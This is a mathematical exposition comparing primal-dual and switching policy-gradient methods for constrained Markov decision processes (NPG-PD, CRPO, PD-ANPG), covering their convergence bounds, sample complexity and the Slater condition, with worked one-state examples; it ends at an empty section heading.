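Theorem 9 covers tabular softmax policies with exact gradients. The proof starts from the uniform policy and λ_0 = 0, although Ding and colleagues state that convergence holds from any starting point. The step sizes are

α = 2 log|A| and β = 2(1−γ)/√T.

With sums over t = 0, …, T−1, the iterates satisfy

(1/T) Σ_t [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] ≤ 7 / ((1−γ)²√T),

[ (1/T) Σ_t (J_1(π_t) − d) ]_+ ≤ (2/ξ + 4ξ) / ((1−γ)²√T).

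Neither bound contains |S| or |A|. Both apply to averages over the run, and the individual policies may cycle around the optimum. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a guarantee for a returned policy, using a method that adds an entropy term. However, its bound is on the order of 1/ε⁷ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε² updates for NPG-PD.

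Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2020) published an earlier version of the theorem in a conference paper, *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They used a multiplier step half as large and stated constants of 4 for the gap and 1/ξ + 4ξ for the violation. They compared the result with a classical bound from online convex optimisation, in which the total violation grows like T^(3/4) and the average shrinks only like T^(−1/4). The NPG-PD bound on the total grows like √T.

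In the one-state example, the later theorem bounds the average gap by 700/√T and the average violation by 1,650/√T. Bringing both bounds below 0.5 takes about 11 million updates, mostly because of the term 4ξ, which is 16 here. More room under the limit therefore makes the bound worse, but a policy with a margin of 4 also has a margin of at least 0.71, so the user may run the algorithm with that smaller ξ. The constant 2/ξ + 4ξ is then 5.7, close to its minimum, and the violation requires only about 1.3 million updates. The gap still requires about 2 million, roughly the number that CRPO's full statement requires in the same example.

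### The Lagrangian improves at every step

The proof of Theorem 9 begins by holding λ_t fixed. The policy step is then an ordinary NPG step for the reward c_0 − λ_t c_1, and such a step with exact values cannot make its own objective worse. Lemma 10 states this for starting states drawn from any distribution μ:

[J_0(π_{t+1}) − J_0(π_t)] − λ_t[J_1(π_{t+1}) − J_1(π_t)] ≥ ((1−γ)/α) E_{s∼μ}[log Z_t(s)] ≥ 0,

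where every J in the formula also starts from μ. To derive it, Ding and colleagues apply the performance difference lemma to π_{t+1} and π_t, substitute the update rule for the advantages and drop a KL divergence, which is never negative. The factor 1−γ comes from the start of each run, because any policy spends at least that share of its discounted time in the starting distribution.

The lemma does not constrain the reward or the cost separately. A step may raise the cost if the reward rises enough to compensate, and it may lower the reward when λ_t is large. Ding and colleagues therefore cannot use the usual proof for unconstrained NPG, in which the value improves at every step, so they analyse averages instead.

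### The average performance is bounded

Lemma 11 compares the iterates with π*. The identity that served for CRPO's reward steps also holds for the combined reward, and now gives

[J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] + λ_t[J_1(π_t) − J_1(π*)] = (D_t − D_{t+1} + E[log Z_t(s)])/α,

with D_t and the expectation defined as in the analysis of CRPO. Summing over t leaves at most log|A|/α from the divergences.

Lemma 10, with μ set to the state distribution of π*, bounds each E[log Z_t]/α by 1/(1−γ) times the improvement of the combined objective at that step. The reward part of these improvements telescopes to at most 1/(1−γ). The cost part would telescope too if λ_t were constant. Since λ moves by at most β/(1−γ) in one iteration and no cost value exceeds 1/(1−γ), the terms that fail to cancel add only an amount of order β/(1−γ)² per iteration. Ding and colleagues bound this amount by 2β/(1−γ)². When we write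 the calculation with a cost instead of their utility, one of the two terms they bound is never positive, so β/(1−γ)² would be enough.

The result, after division by T, is

(1/T) Σ_t { [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] + λ_t[J_1(π_t) − J_1(π*)] } ≤ R,

R = log|A|/(αT) + 1/((1−γ)²T) + 2β/(1−γ)³.

CRPO's switches break this telescoping sum, so its α has to shrink as T grows. NPG-PD changes its objective gradually, and its policy step α appears in R only through log|A|/(αT), so α can stay constant while β shrinks like 1/√T.

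The absence of |S| and |A| is less of a difference between the two algorithms than the theorems suggest. The factor |S||A| in CRPO's rate comes from how Xu and colleagues bound log Z_t. With exact values, a uniform starting policy and rewards and costs between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding bound from the analysis of CRPO gives a tolerance of

η = √(log|A|/2) / ((1−γ)²√T)

for a suitable α of order 1/√T. CRPO's average gap and its violation are then both at most η. This bound has the same dependence on γ and T as Theorem 9, depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, and does not involve ξ.

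### A comparison multiplier gives both bounds

Lemma 11 bounds the gap plus the excess cost weighted by the changing λ_t. The remaining task is to replace λ_t by a fixed number λ. Take any λ in the algorithm's interval. Projecting onto the interval cannot move the multiplier further from λ, so

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² + 2β(λ_t − λ)(J_1(π_t) − d) + β²/(1−γ)².

Summing from λ_0 = 0, and using the fact that the last squared distance is not negative, gives

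(1/T) Σ_t (λ − λ_t)(J_1(π_t) − d) ≤ λ²/(2βT) + β/(2(1−γ)²).

Now add this to Lemma 11. Since π* is feasible, J_1(π_t) − J_1(π*) is at least J_1(π_t) − d, and the terms with λ_t cancel. What is left is

(1/T) Σ_t [J_0(π*) − J_0(π_t)] + λ · (1/T) Σ_t (J_1(π_t) − d) ≤ R + λ²/(2βT) + β/(2(1−γ)²).

The bound on the optimality gap comes from setting λ = 0, which makes the added inequality describe the drift of the multiplier. The multiplier grows only when the cost exceeds the limit, so it cannot have been large mainly in iterations with slack, and slack can therefore offset only a small part of the gap. With the prescribed step sizes, the right-hand side is at most 6.5/((1−γ)²√T), and Ding and colleagues round the constant up to 7.

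The proof so far has not used ξ or strong duality. It requires a feasible π* and a multiplier that stays nonnegative, so the bound on the gap would hold with any upper limit on λ or no limit at all.

The bound on the violation depends on ξ. If the average excess cost is positive, we set λ to the top of the interval, 2/((1−γ)ξ). The left side then has the form that Lemma 4 requires, except that it contains averages over T policies instead of the values of one. Averaging the occupancy measures, as in the two-state example, gives a single policy with these values. Lemma 4 applies to that policy with C = 2/((1−γ)ξ), which is at least 2λ* by Lemma 3. That policy's violation is therefore at most (1−γ)ξ times the right-hand side.

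The margin therefore enters through the bound on λ*, which determines how large the comparison multiplier has to be, and through the distance that λ would have to travel from 0 to reach it. The squared distance gives the term λ²/(2βT), which grows like 1/ξ². After the multiplication by (1−γ)ξ, it becomes

2/(β(1−γ)ξT) = 1/((1−γ)²ξ√T).

This is where the 1/ξ in the theorem comes from. The same step multiplies all the other terms by ξ, which produces the 4ξ. β should be of order 1/√T because a larger β increases the terms proportional to β and a smaller one increases the term proportional to 1/(βT).

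The calculation gives a coefficient of 1 for the 1/ξ term, so the printed 2/ξ is larger than necessary. With the smaller multiplier step from 2020, the same calculation gives 2/ξ, twice what the 2020 theorem states.

### Without the natural gradient, the proved rate is slower

The fast rate depends on the form of the policy update as well as on the multiplier. Ding and colleagues also analyse a simpler method, PG-PD, which treats the probabilities π(a|s) themselves as the parameters. It adds an ordinary gradient of the Lagrangian and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. Their Theorem 6 bounds both the average gap and the average violation by a constant times

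|S||A| · M² / ((1−γ)⁶ T^(1/4)),

where M is the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time π* spends in a state and the probability of starting there. Every state must have a positive starting probability. Reducing the error by a factor of ten takes ten thousand times as many updates, compared with a hundred times as many under Theorem 9.

The theorem also requires a starting policy whose reward is at least that of π*. A policy that maximises reward regardless of cost meets this condition, but finding one means solving an unconstrained MDP first. In the one-state example, the uniform policy qualifies with a reward of 5, but a policy that plays fast 10 per cent of the time does not.

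Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and optimality of policy gradient primal-dual method*, explain that the multiplicative form of the NPG update is missing here, so they cannot use the performance difference lemma in the same way. They rely on the convexity of the problem in the occupancy measure. Let x_t be the amount by which the current Lagrangian value falls short of its value at π*, divided by a constant of the problem. Moving part of the way toward the occupancy measure of π* shows that, while x_t is between 0 and 1,

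x_{t+1} ≤ x_t − x_t²/2 + 1/(4√T).

The term x_t²/2 is the progress from the policy step, and 1/(4√T) is the disturbance from the moving multiplier. When x_t shrinks to order T^(−1/4), the progress falls to order 1/√T, the same order as the disturbance, so this argument cannot show that the shortfall gets any smaller.

Without a constraint, both gradient methods have faster convergence guarantees. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) surveys earlier results and lists rates of 1/T for softmax NPG and 1/√T for the projected policy gradient with a small constant step. In both cases, the rate with a constraint is the square root of the rate without one.

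The exponent 1/4 may partly be due to the proof. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proved a rate of T^(−1/3) for a policy-gradient primal-dual method. The result covers any objective that is concave in the occupancy measure, including the linear objective of a CMDP. The rate improves to T^(−1/2) if the objective is strongly concave, which a linear objective is not.

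### The one-state example

Suppose NPG-PD runs on the example with limit 4, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, starting from equal probabilities and λ = 0. A CRPO step raised the log-odds of playing fast by 10α when it used the reward and lowered them by 10α when it used the cost. An NPG-PD step combines both, weighting the cost by λ_t, so it changes the log-odds by 10α(1 − λ_t) = 0.5(1 − λ_t). The policy therefore moves toward fast whenever λ_t is below 1, regardless of the current cost.

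| Iteration t | Multiplier λ_t | Probability of fast | J_0 and J_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 8.1 |

The starting policy exceeds the limit by 1, yet the first four steps all increase the cost. The multiplier is β times the running total of excess cost, so it does not pass λ* = 1 until that total passes 1/β = 10. This happens at iteration 4, when the policy plays fast with probability 0.81 and the cost is 8.1, about twice the limit. CRPO with the same α and a tolerance of 0.5 took a cost step immediately, because its rule depends only on the current cost.

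The delay also occurs when the cost falls. The cost drops to 3.6, below the limit, at iteration 9, but by then λ has reached 2.67, so the policy keeps moving toward slow. Xu and colleagues criticise this behaviour in primal-dual methods.

The steps agree with Lemma 10. In the first step, the reward and the cost both rise by 1.2 and λ is 0, so the combined objective rises by 1.2. Between iterations 5 and 6, the reward and the cost both fall by 0.36. With λ = 1.44, the lower cost outweighs the lost reward, and the combined objective rises by 0.16.

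The length of the delay, and how far the cost rises in the meantime, depend on the step sizes. With β = 1, λ reaches 1 after one iteration, the cost never exceeds 6.2, and it is below the limit by iteration 3. But by then the multiplier has reached its maximum of 5, and one step later the cost has fallen to 0.7 and most of the reward is gone. If β stays at 0.1 and α is ten times smaller, λ takes eight iterations to pass 1, but the cost only rises to 5.6. CRPO's immediate reaction also depends on its settings. With a tolerance of 1.5, the starting cost of 5 would have been acceptable, and CRPO would have begun with a reward step. The run with α = 0.05 and β = 0.1 therefore shows how a learned multiplier causes a delay, but not which algorithm is better in general.

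The step sizes in Theorem 9 make the delay much longer. For T = 100 they are α = 1.39 and β = 0.02. After the first step, the policy almost always plays fast, at a cost of 10. The multiplier λ passes 1 at iteration 10, but by then the log-odds of playing fast are about 76, and λ has to stay above 1 for several more iterations to reverse them. The cost remains close to 10 until iteration 19, then drops almost to 0 in a single step. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the average violation at T = 100 by 165, while no policy in this problem can exceed the limit by more than 6.

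## From iterations to samples: how accurate the value estimates must be

The bounds so far count policy updates. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities also has to estimate values for each update, so the total number of samples is the number of updates times the samples used per update. The analyses of CRPO and NPG-PD both use about 1/ε² samples for each of about 1/ε² updates, for a total of about 1/ε⁴. Later primal-dual methods need only a few noisy samples per update. A switching method cannot easily do the same, because its cost estimate has to be accurate enough to compare with a threshold.

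### CRPO's critic

For the proof of CRPO's guarantee, Xu and colleagues require

‖Q̄_i − Q_i‖₂ ≤ √((1−γ)|S||A|/T)

at every iteration. A longer run therefore needs a more accurate critic. After K transitions, their Lemma 2 bounds the error of temporal-difference learning by

O( log(|S|²|A|²K²/δ) / ((1−γ)K^(σ/2)) ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and the critic's k-th step size is of order 1/k^σ. The exponent σ can be as close to 1 as the user likes, so the error shrinks almost like 1/√K. Setting the two expressions equal gives K of order T, up to logarithms. Since T is of order 1/ε², the total T · K is of order 1/ε⁴.

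Each transition includes the reward and all the costs, so the same data can train every critic. The count also assumes that each critic starts from arbitrary values, although the previous estimates would be a good starting point because consecutive policies differ little.

Xu and colleagues give four different formulas for the number of transitions per update. The table leaves out logarithms, sets σ = 1 and multiplies each formula by T = |S||A|/((1−γ)³ε²). The last row combines Lemma 2 with the accuracy requirement directly.

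| Where the formula appears | Transitions per update | Total transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, main text | T/(1−γ)² | \|S\|²\|A\|² / ((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) |
| Lemma 8, statement | T | \|S\|²\|A\|² / ((1−γ)⁶ε⁴) |
| Lemma 8, proof | T/((1−γ)²\|S\|\|A\|) | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) |
| Theorem 3, full statement | T/((1−γ)\|S\|\|A\|) | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)⁷ε⁴) |
| Lemma 2 and the required accuracy | T/((1−γ)³\|S\|\|A\|) | \|S\|\|A\| / ((1−γ)⁹ε⁴) |

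All five agree on 1/ε⁴. At γ = 0.9, the last two differ by a factor of 100.

### A noisy estimate can flip the switch

The critic's estimates determine the direction of each step, which policies enter N_0 and whether the next step is a reward step or a cost step. In the one-state example, suppose CRPO estimated the cost by counting the fast actions in a single run that stops after each step with probability 0.1. This estimate is correct on average, but its noise makes the threshold test unreliable. With a threshold of 4.5, a policy with a true cost of 4.26 should pass, but it does so only 65 per cent of the time. A policy with a cost of 5 should fail, but it passes 59 per cent of the time. Even the always-fast policy, with a cost of 10, passes 34 per cent of the time.

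Averaging fixes this, but it takes many runs. At a true cost of 4.26, the estimate from one run has a standard deviation of about 4.3, so reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 7,500 runs. Errors in the test also do not cancel over the iterations, because the policies that wrongly enter N_0 are the ones whose costs the critic underestimated.

Xu and colleagues therefore require every estimate to be accurate with high probability. They allow a failure probability of δ/T at each iteration, so the probability of any failure during the run is at most δ. This requirement adds few samples, because the bound in Lemma 2 depends only logarithmically on the failure probability. If they had only a bound on the mean squared error, they would need Markov's inequality, which would multiply K by a further factor of T/δ and bring the total number of samples to order 1/ε⁶.

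A bound on the total error over the run would be easier to get and would be enough for the optimality gap, but not for the violation, which is averaged only over N_0, and N_0 may be a small part of the run. The printed proof is also incomplete, because its sum of errors includes only the reward critic at reward steps, while the violation depends on the cost critics at those steps. Requiring all m+1 critics to be accurate at every iteration fixes this and adds only a logarithmic factor.

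### Actions that the policy has almost abandoned

Lemma 2 also assumes that the stationary distribution of every softmax policy is non-degenerate. This distribution gives the long-run share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair, and the critic's training transitions start from states drawn from it. A pair with a share of zero never appears in the data, so its estimate never improves. The assumption therefore fails in problems where the agent leaves its starting state and never returns, even though the discounted values depend heavily on what happens in that state.

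Positive shares may still be too small to be useful. If the one-state example had a third action, "waste", with reward 0 and cost 1, each reward step would make waste less likely relative to fast, and each cost step would make it less likely relative to slow. With α = 0.01 and a uniform starting policy, its probability would fall to about 10⁻²² after 1,000 updates, so no realistic amount of on-policy data would include it.

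Any correct bound on the critic's error must therefore depend on the smallest share. In Lemma 2 this dependence can only be in the constant that O(·) hides, and the assumption does not bound the share away from zero, since softmax policies can come arbitrarily close to deterministic ones. But the required norm is stricter than the proof needs, because the critic's errors enter the proof as averages over the actions of π_t, π_{t+1} and π*. A poor estimate for waste would therefore do little harm. The problem is serious if π_t gives almost no probability to an action that π* uses.

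### Rollouts and regression for NPG-PD

Ding and colleagues avoid estimating a full table of values. They use the fact that the NPG direction solves a least-squares problem. In the cost notation, and up to a factor of 1−γ, it is the vector w that minimises

E[ (A_0(s,a) − λA_1(s,a) − w · ∇log π_θ(a|s))² ],

where the pairs (s,a) appear in proportion to the policy's discounted visits. Stochastic gradient descent can solve this problem one sample at a time. It draws a pair by running the policy for a random number of steps, estimates the advantage from further runs and moves w a little to reduce the squared error.

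*Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) explains where 1/ε⁴ comes from in analyses of this kind. After H regression steps, the estimated direction has an error of order 1/√H. If the proof includes this full error at every update, then after K updates both the gap and the violation are of order 1/√H + 1/√K. Reducing both terms to ε takes about 1/ε² regression steps for each of about 1/ε² updates, or about 1/ε⁴ steps in total.

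Ding and colleagues state this rate for two sample-based versions of NPG-PD, one for tabular policies (Theorem 27) and one for general smooth policies (Theorem 26). For general policies, more data does not remove all the error, because the policy class may be too limited. In their 2020 conference paper, they needed 1/ε⁶ samples and assumed that the value estimates were bounded. Estimates from runs that stop at random are not bounded, because a run can last arbitrarily long, although the total reward has finite mean and variance. The later version uses a stochastic gradient method that does not need the bound, and they credit this change for the improvement to 1/ε⁴.

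The 1/ε⁴ bound is measured in transitions for CRPO and in trajectories for NPG-PD. A trajectory that stops after each step with probability 1−γ lasts 1/(1−γ) transitions on average, so converting NPG-PD's bound to transitions multiplies it by 1/(1−γ) and leaves the power of ε unchanged.

### The printed constants at γ = 0.9

Take γ = 0.9, rewards and costs between 0 and 1, a uniform starting policy and a target of 0.1 for the optimality gap alone. Theorem 9 bounds NPG-PD's average gap by 700/√T, so it needs 49 million updates. For CRPO, the full statement bounds the gap by

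2√(|S||A|) / ((1−γ)^1.5 √T) · (D_0 + 3 + 3c_max + 2c_max²),

with c_max = 1 and D_0 at most log|A|. This gives 60 million updates for the one-state example, where |S||A| = 2, and 85 billion for a problem with 200 states and 10 actions.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because Theorem 9 assumes exact gradients while CRPO's bound allows for estimated values. The term 3 + 3c_max in the bracket accounts for critic error. The second CRPO row below removes this term, and the third uses the Hoeffding bound from the analysis of CRPO instead of the printed bound on log Z_t.

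| Bound on the optimality gap | Values | Updates, \|S\|\|A\| = 2 | Updates, \|S\|\|A\| = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPG-PD, Theorem 9 | exact | 49 million | 49 million |
| CRPO, full statement | estimated | 60 million | 85 billion |
| CRPO, without the critic terms | exact | 5.8 million | 15 billion |
| CRPO, with the Hoeffding bound | exact | 350,000 | 1.2 million |

With exact values and the better inequality, CRPO's bound is much lower than NPG-PD's in both problems. This does not show that CRPO is faster, because a more careful analysis would lower NPG-PD's constant too.

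The gap alone is also a poor way to judge a primal-dual method. The multiplier starts at 0 and hardly moves when β is very small, so NPG-PD then maximises only the reward. At β = 0, the same proof shows that the gap falls below 0.1 after about a thousand updates, with no control over the cost. Mondal and Aggarwal point out this trade-off for their own algorithm, where a smaller multiplier step improves the reward bound but worsens the violation bound. If the violation must also be below 0.1 and the Slater margin is ξ = 0.1, Theorem 9 requires about 420 million updates.

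CRPO needs far more samples than updates, because each update requires accurate value estimates. With 60 million updates and |S||A| = 2, the required accuracy is about 0.00006, for values that range from 0 to 10. An average of independent samples with standard deviation 1 reaches this accuracy after about 300 million samples. At 300 million samples per update, the whole run takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ samples.

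### Whether the table size has to matter

The factor |S||A| in CRPO's update count comes from the bound on log Z_t. Xu and colleagues derive this bound using the Euclidean length of the parameter step, which is proportional to the length of the vector of all Q values. This vector has |S||A| entries, each at most c_max/(1−γ), so its length is at most √(|S||A|) · c_max/(1−γ). The printed bound has |S||A| instead of the square root, so it is looser than this approach requires.

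The Hoeffding bound, which does not depend on |S|, still holds when the values are estimates. If the algorithm clips every estimate to the range of possible values, the exponent in Z_t has the same range as before. If no estimate is off by more than e, the critic adds at most 2e/(1−γ) to the error at each step, and the test at a cost step adds at most another e.

In the one-state example, CRPO can then reach a gap and a violation of at most 0.1 with 1.4 million updates and value estimates accurate to 0.002. If each sample has standard deviation 1, that accuracy takes about 250,000 samples per update, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ in total. This is about 50,000 times fewer than the previous figure, which was for the same algorithm with a different tolerance and step size. The total still grows like 1/ε⁴.

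The number of samples must grow with the number of state-action pairs, because a critic that must be accurate for every pair needs data on every pair, however few updates the algorithm makes. This is also true of NPG-PD, whose exact-gradient bound is independent of |S| and |A| because the theorem assumes that all the values are known. The lower bounds discussed later show that no other method can avoid this dependence.

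### Noise that averages out

Mondal and Aggarwal's algorithm, Primal-Dual Accelerated Natural Policy Gradient (PD-ANPG), reduces the total to about 1/ε² transitions. It has the same structure as the sampled NPG-PD. Each update approximately solves the regression with H stochastic gradient steps and uses ω, the average of the second half of the results, as the policy direction. It then updates the multiplier with the cost of a single run.

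The improvement comes from a more careful account of how an error in ω affects progress. For a small step α, the change in the divergence from π* is almost linear in ω. Noise with mean zero therefore cancels on average in this linear part. What remains is the bias, the difference between the average of ω and the exact direction. The noise itself enters only through the square of ω, with an extra factor of α. Lemma 3 of Mondal and Aggarwal has the form

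average Lagrangian gap ≤ √ε_bias + C_1 · (bias of ω) + C_2 · α · (mean square of ω) + D_0/(αK),

where C_1 and C_2 are constants and ε_bias measures the limits of the policy class. Earlier analyses had the full error of ω in place of its bias, which is why they needed about 1/ε² regression steps per update.

The bias shrinks much faster than the full error. The regression loss is quadratic and its gradient estimates are correct on average, so the expected iterate follows exactly the path of noiseless gradient descent. The error on that path decreases exponentially in H, so H only has to grow like log(1/ε). The number of updates K is of order 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²), and each regression step takes about 1/(1−γ) transitions, so the total number of transitions is of order 1/((1−γ)⁷ε²), up to logarithms.

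The saving of a factor of 1/ε² does not seem to come from the acceleration in the algorithm's name. Mondal and Aggarwal use a momentum method for the regression, but with their constants, its proved exponential rate is of the same order as plain gradient descent's. The average of plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant step also follows a noise-free path, so the same argument should work without momentum as long as the variance stays bounded.

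The multiplier update also works with noisy estimates. It changes the multiplier by β times the estimated excess cost. Because this change is linear in the estimate, errors from single runs largely cancel over many updates. In CRPO, only the policy step is linear. Even if CRPO used noisy directions for its policy steps, keeping the error in the threshold test to order ε would still take about 1/ε² runs per update. By this kind of argument, the test alone keeps the total at 1/ε⁴ runs.

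### What the faster rate assumes

PD-ANPG's theorem assumes the Slater condition, smooth log-probabilities, and a constant μ_F > 0, independent of θ, such that every eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F(θ) is at least μ_F. Without this lower bound, the regression could converge arbitrarily slowly.

Tabular softmax policies do not satisfy this condition. Adding the same number to all the parameters of one state leaves the policy unchanged, so F(θ) always has an eigenvalue of zero. Removing the redundant parameter does not solve the problem, because F can still approach zero. In the one-state example, a policy whose only parameter is the log-odds of fast has F = p(1−p), which is 0.24 at the optimum but approaches zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The faster rate therefore does not directly replace the tabular rates of CRPO and NPG-PD. Mondal and Aggarwal cite their earlier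 work for a class of policies that meets their conditions.

The constants also depend heavily on μ_F. In the formula for K, the dominant term grows like d²/μ_F⁶, where d is the number of policy parameters. If the one-state run always stays between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, then μ_F = 0.09. For ε = 0.1 and ξ = 4, the formula then gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ updates, ignoring a constant that can only increase the number. This is more than the rough total for CRPO above, so the advantage of 1/ε² over 1/ε⁴ appears in these bounds only at much smaller ε.

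### The published rates together

In their table of earlier results, Mondal and Aggarwal list 1/((1−γ)⁷ε⁴) for tabular CRPO, which matches the count in Xu and colleagues' full statement. For softmax NPG-PD they list a sample complexity of 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²), whereas Ding and colleagues report 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ trajectories. The exact-gradient theorem would give the listed NPG-PD figure if each update used one trajectory, so the figure looks like an iteration count.

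They also list 1/ε³ for PMD-PD and 1/ε⁴ for a conservative version of NPG-PD. An online natural actor-critic method by Zeng, Doan and Romberg has a rate of 1/ε⁶. It updates the critic, the policy and the multiplier together from one continuing run, without pausing to evaluate each policy.

| Method | Setting | Unit | Rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPO | tabular softmax, temporal-difference critic | transitions | 1/ε⁴, up to logarithms and with σ close to 1 | non-degenerate stationary distribution for every policy; training states drawn from it |
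| NPG-PD, 2020 version | sampled gradients | trajectories | 1/ε⁶ | Slater condition; bounded value estimates |
| NPG-PD, later version | tabular softmax, regression on rollouts | trajectories | 1/ε⁴ | Slater condition |
| Online natural actor-critic | softmax | transitions | 1/ε⁶ | data from one continuing run |
| PD-ANPG | general smooth policies | transitions | 1/((1−γ)⁷ε²), up to logarithms and an error from the policy class | Slater condition; smooth log-probabilities; Fisher eigenvalues of at least μ_F |

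## What the Slater condition buys, and what happens without it

The guarantees for NPG-PD and PD-ANPG assume the Slater condition, but CRPO's does not. For finite CMDPs, this difference is smaller than it looks because strong duality holds even without a strictly feasible policy.

In the analysis of primal-dual methods, the Slater condition ensures strong duality for general convex problems. It also gives an explicit upper bound on the optimal multiplier λ*, and NPG-PD uses twice that bound as the upper limit for λ.

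### The best reward as a function of the limit

Let v(d) be the highest reward achievable when the cost limit is d. In a convex problem v is concave. An optimal multiplier is the slope of a straight line that touches the graph of v at d and never falls below it:

v(d') ≤ v(d) + λ*(d' − d) for every d'.

If some policy has a cost of at most d − ξ, the limit d lies inside the range where v is defined, and a concave function has such a line at every point inside that range. The line's slope is at most the average slope of v between d − ξ and d, which is (v(d) − v(d−ξ))/ξ. This is Lemma 3 of Ding and colleagues in geometric form.

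Without a strictly feasible policy, d is the lowest limit that any policy can meet. In a convex problem, v can have an infinite slope or a jump at this limit. Suppose first that we maximise x subject to x² ≤ d. Then v(d) = √d, which has infinite slope at d = 0, so no finite multiplier is optimal. Now suppose that we maximise 1 − e^(−x) subject to x²/y ≤ d, where y can be any positive number. At d = 0 the constraint forces x = 0, so the optimum is 0. For any d > 0, a large enough y allows x to be arbitrarily large, so v jumps to 1. The dual optimum at d = 0 is also 1, so strong duality fails there even though the problem is convex.

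In a finite CMDP, v has no jump and no infinite slope at the edge, because the optimal value of a linear program is a piecewise linear function of its limits, with finitely many pieces. This is the standard duality theorem of linear programming, by which a program with a finite optimum has a dual that attains the same value. A CMDP with at least one feasible policy has a finite optimum because no policy earns more than 1/(1−γ).

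*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno et al., 2024) sketches another proof of strong duality. Because the Lagrangian is linear in the occupancy measure, Sion's minimax theorem justifies exchanging the maximum over policies with the minimum over λ. This proof doesn't need a Slater policy either, but unlike the linear programming proof, it does not show that a finite λ* exists.

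The one-state example with limit d = 0 illustrates this. Only the always-slow policy is feasible, so ξ = 0. The Lagrangian is 10p(1−λ). For every λ ≥ 1, its maximum over p is 0, which equals the constrained optimum, so every such λ is an optimal multiplier. Lemma 3 would give the bound 0/0.

NPG-PD still has a guarantee here. In the violation proof, Ding and colleagues compare λ_t with a fixed multiplier that has to be at least 2λ*, and they use ξ only to find one. With this multiplier set to 2, the same calculation bounds the average violation by about 420/√T for large T.

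The upper end of the interval is also unnecessary with exact gradients. Each inequality in the proof of Theorem 9 still holds if the projection only keeps λ nonnegative, and the step sizes do not contain ξ, so a user could run the algorithm without knowing the margin. With sampled gradients, an upper end is more useful because λ multiplies the noise in the cost estimates.

### A small margin

Suppose fast costs 0.01 per step instead of 1, and the limit is 0.05. The reward is still 10p, but the cost is 0.1p, so the optimum is p = 0.5 with reward 5. The always-slow policy gives ξ = 0.05. The Lagrangian is p(10 − 0.1λ) + 0.05λ, which makes λ* = 100. Lemma 3 gives 5/0.05 = 100, which again equals λ*.

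Theorem 9 bounds the average violation by

(2/0.05 + 4·0.05) / (0.1²√T) = 4,020/√T.

No policy can exceed the limit by more than 0.05, so the bound on the violation is uninformative until T passes about 6.5 billion. The bound on the gap remains 700/√T.

Most of this pessimism is justified for the prescribed step sizes. The multiplier step is β = 0.2/√T and the excess cost is at most 0.05, so λ rises by at most 0.01/√T per iteration. The policy moves toward fast until λ reaches 100, then needs about as many iterations again to undo the accumulated log-odds, by which time λ is near 200. The two phases together take about 20,000√T iterations, which is the whole run when T is 400 million. In a run of that length, the policy therefore plays fast almost all the time, at twice the permitted cost. In longer runs, λ swings between about 0 and 200, so the average violation can be as high as 1,000/√T,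 a quarter of the theorem's bound.

Changing the units fixes this. If the cost and the limit are multiplied by 100, fast has a cost of 1, the limit is 5 and λ* is 1. The multiplier then reaches the level that reverses the policy after about 2√T iterations, and the average violation in the original units is at most about 0.1/√T, which is 10,000 times smaller than before.

Rescaling stops working when another action already has the maximum cost. If the problem also contains the action "waste", with reward 0 and cost 1, multiplying the costs by 100 violates the theorem's assumption that they lie between 0 and 1. The optimal multiplier is still 100, although neither the optimal policy nor the safe one uses waste.

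CRPO's bound does not contain ξ, but the example shows that CRPO can meet a bound of ε without the constraint affecting the policy it learns. With a tolerance of 0.1, CRPO takes a cost step only when the cost exceeds 0.15. Even the always-fast policy costs only 0.1, so CRPO never takes a cost step and converges to always fast. The theorem still holds, because the violation is 0.05 and the gap is −5.

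The constraint has no effect unless the tolerance η is below 0.05, and the result is close to π* only when η is far below that. Each 0.01 of extra cost adds 1 unit of reward, so a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.02 earns 7 instead of 5. To keep the violation to at most 10 per cent of the limit, η must be 0.005. Reducing η from 0.1 to 0.005 multiplies the number of updates by 400 and the number of samples, which grows like 1/ε⁴, by 160,000.

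The table gives the number of updates that each bound requires for a violation of at most 0.005 in the original units. Both rows assume exact values. The CRPO row uses the Hoeffding bound, which is sharper than the published one. The rows are therefore better for judging the effect of scale than for ranking the algorithms.

| Bound | Costs as given | Costs and limit multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
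| NPG-PD, Theorem 9 | 650 billion | 1.3 million |
| CRPO, with the Hoeffding bound | 139 million | 14,000 |

In the rescaled problem, the bound on the gap is looser, at about 0.6 for NPG-PD and 0.5 for CRPO, where the optimum is 5. Using a single ε for reward and cost makes sense only when both are on comparable scales. CRPO's sample count also depends on the Slater margin again if the returned policy must not violate the limit at all.

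### Finding the margin

If the user already knows a strictly safe policy, such as driving slowly or leaving a machine idle, the margin by which that policy stays under the limit is a valid value for ξ.

If no strictly feasible policy is known, an algorithm can search for one. With a single constraint, minimising the cost is an ordinary MDP, which any unconstrained method can solve. The search can stop once it finds a policy whose estimated cost is below the limit by more than the estimation error. The gap minus that error is then a safe lower bound on ξ. In the small-margin example, the error must be below 0.05, which takes a number of runs proportional to 1/0.05² because the error of an average over n runs shrinks as 1/√n. With several constraints, the search must find one policy whose costs are strictly below all their limits.

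### When the policy class is too small

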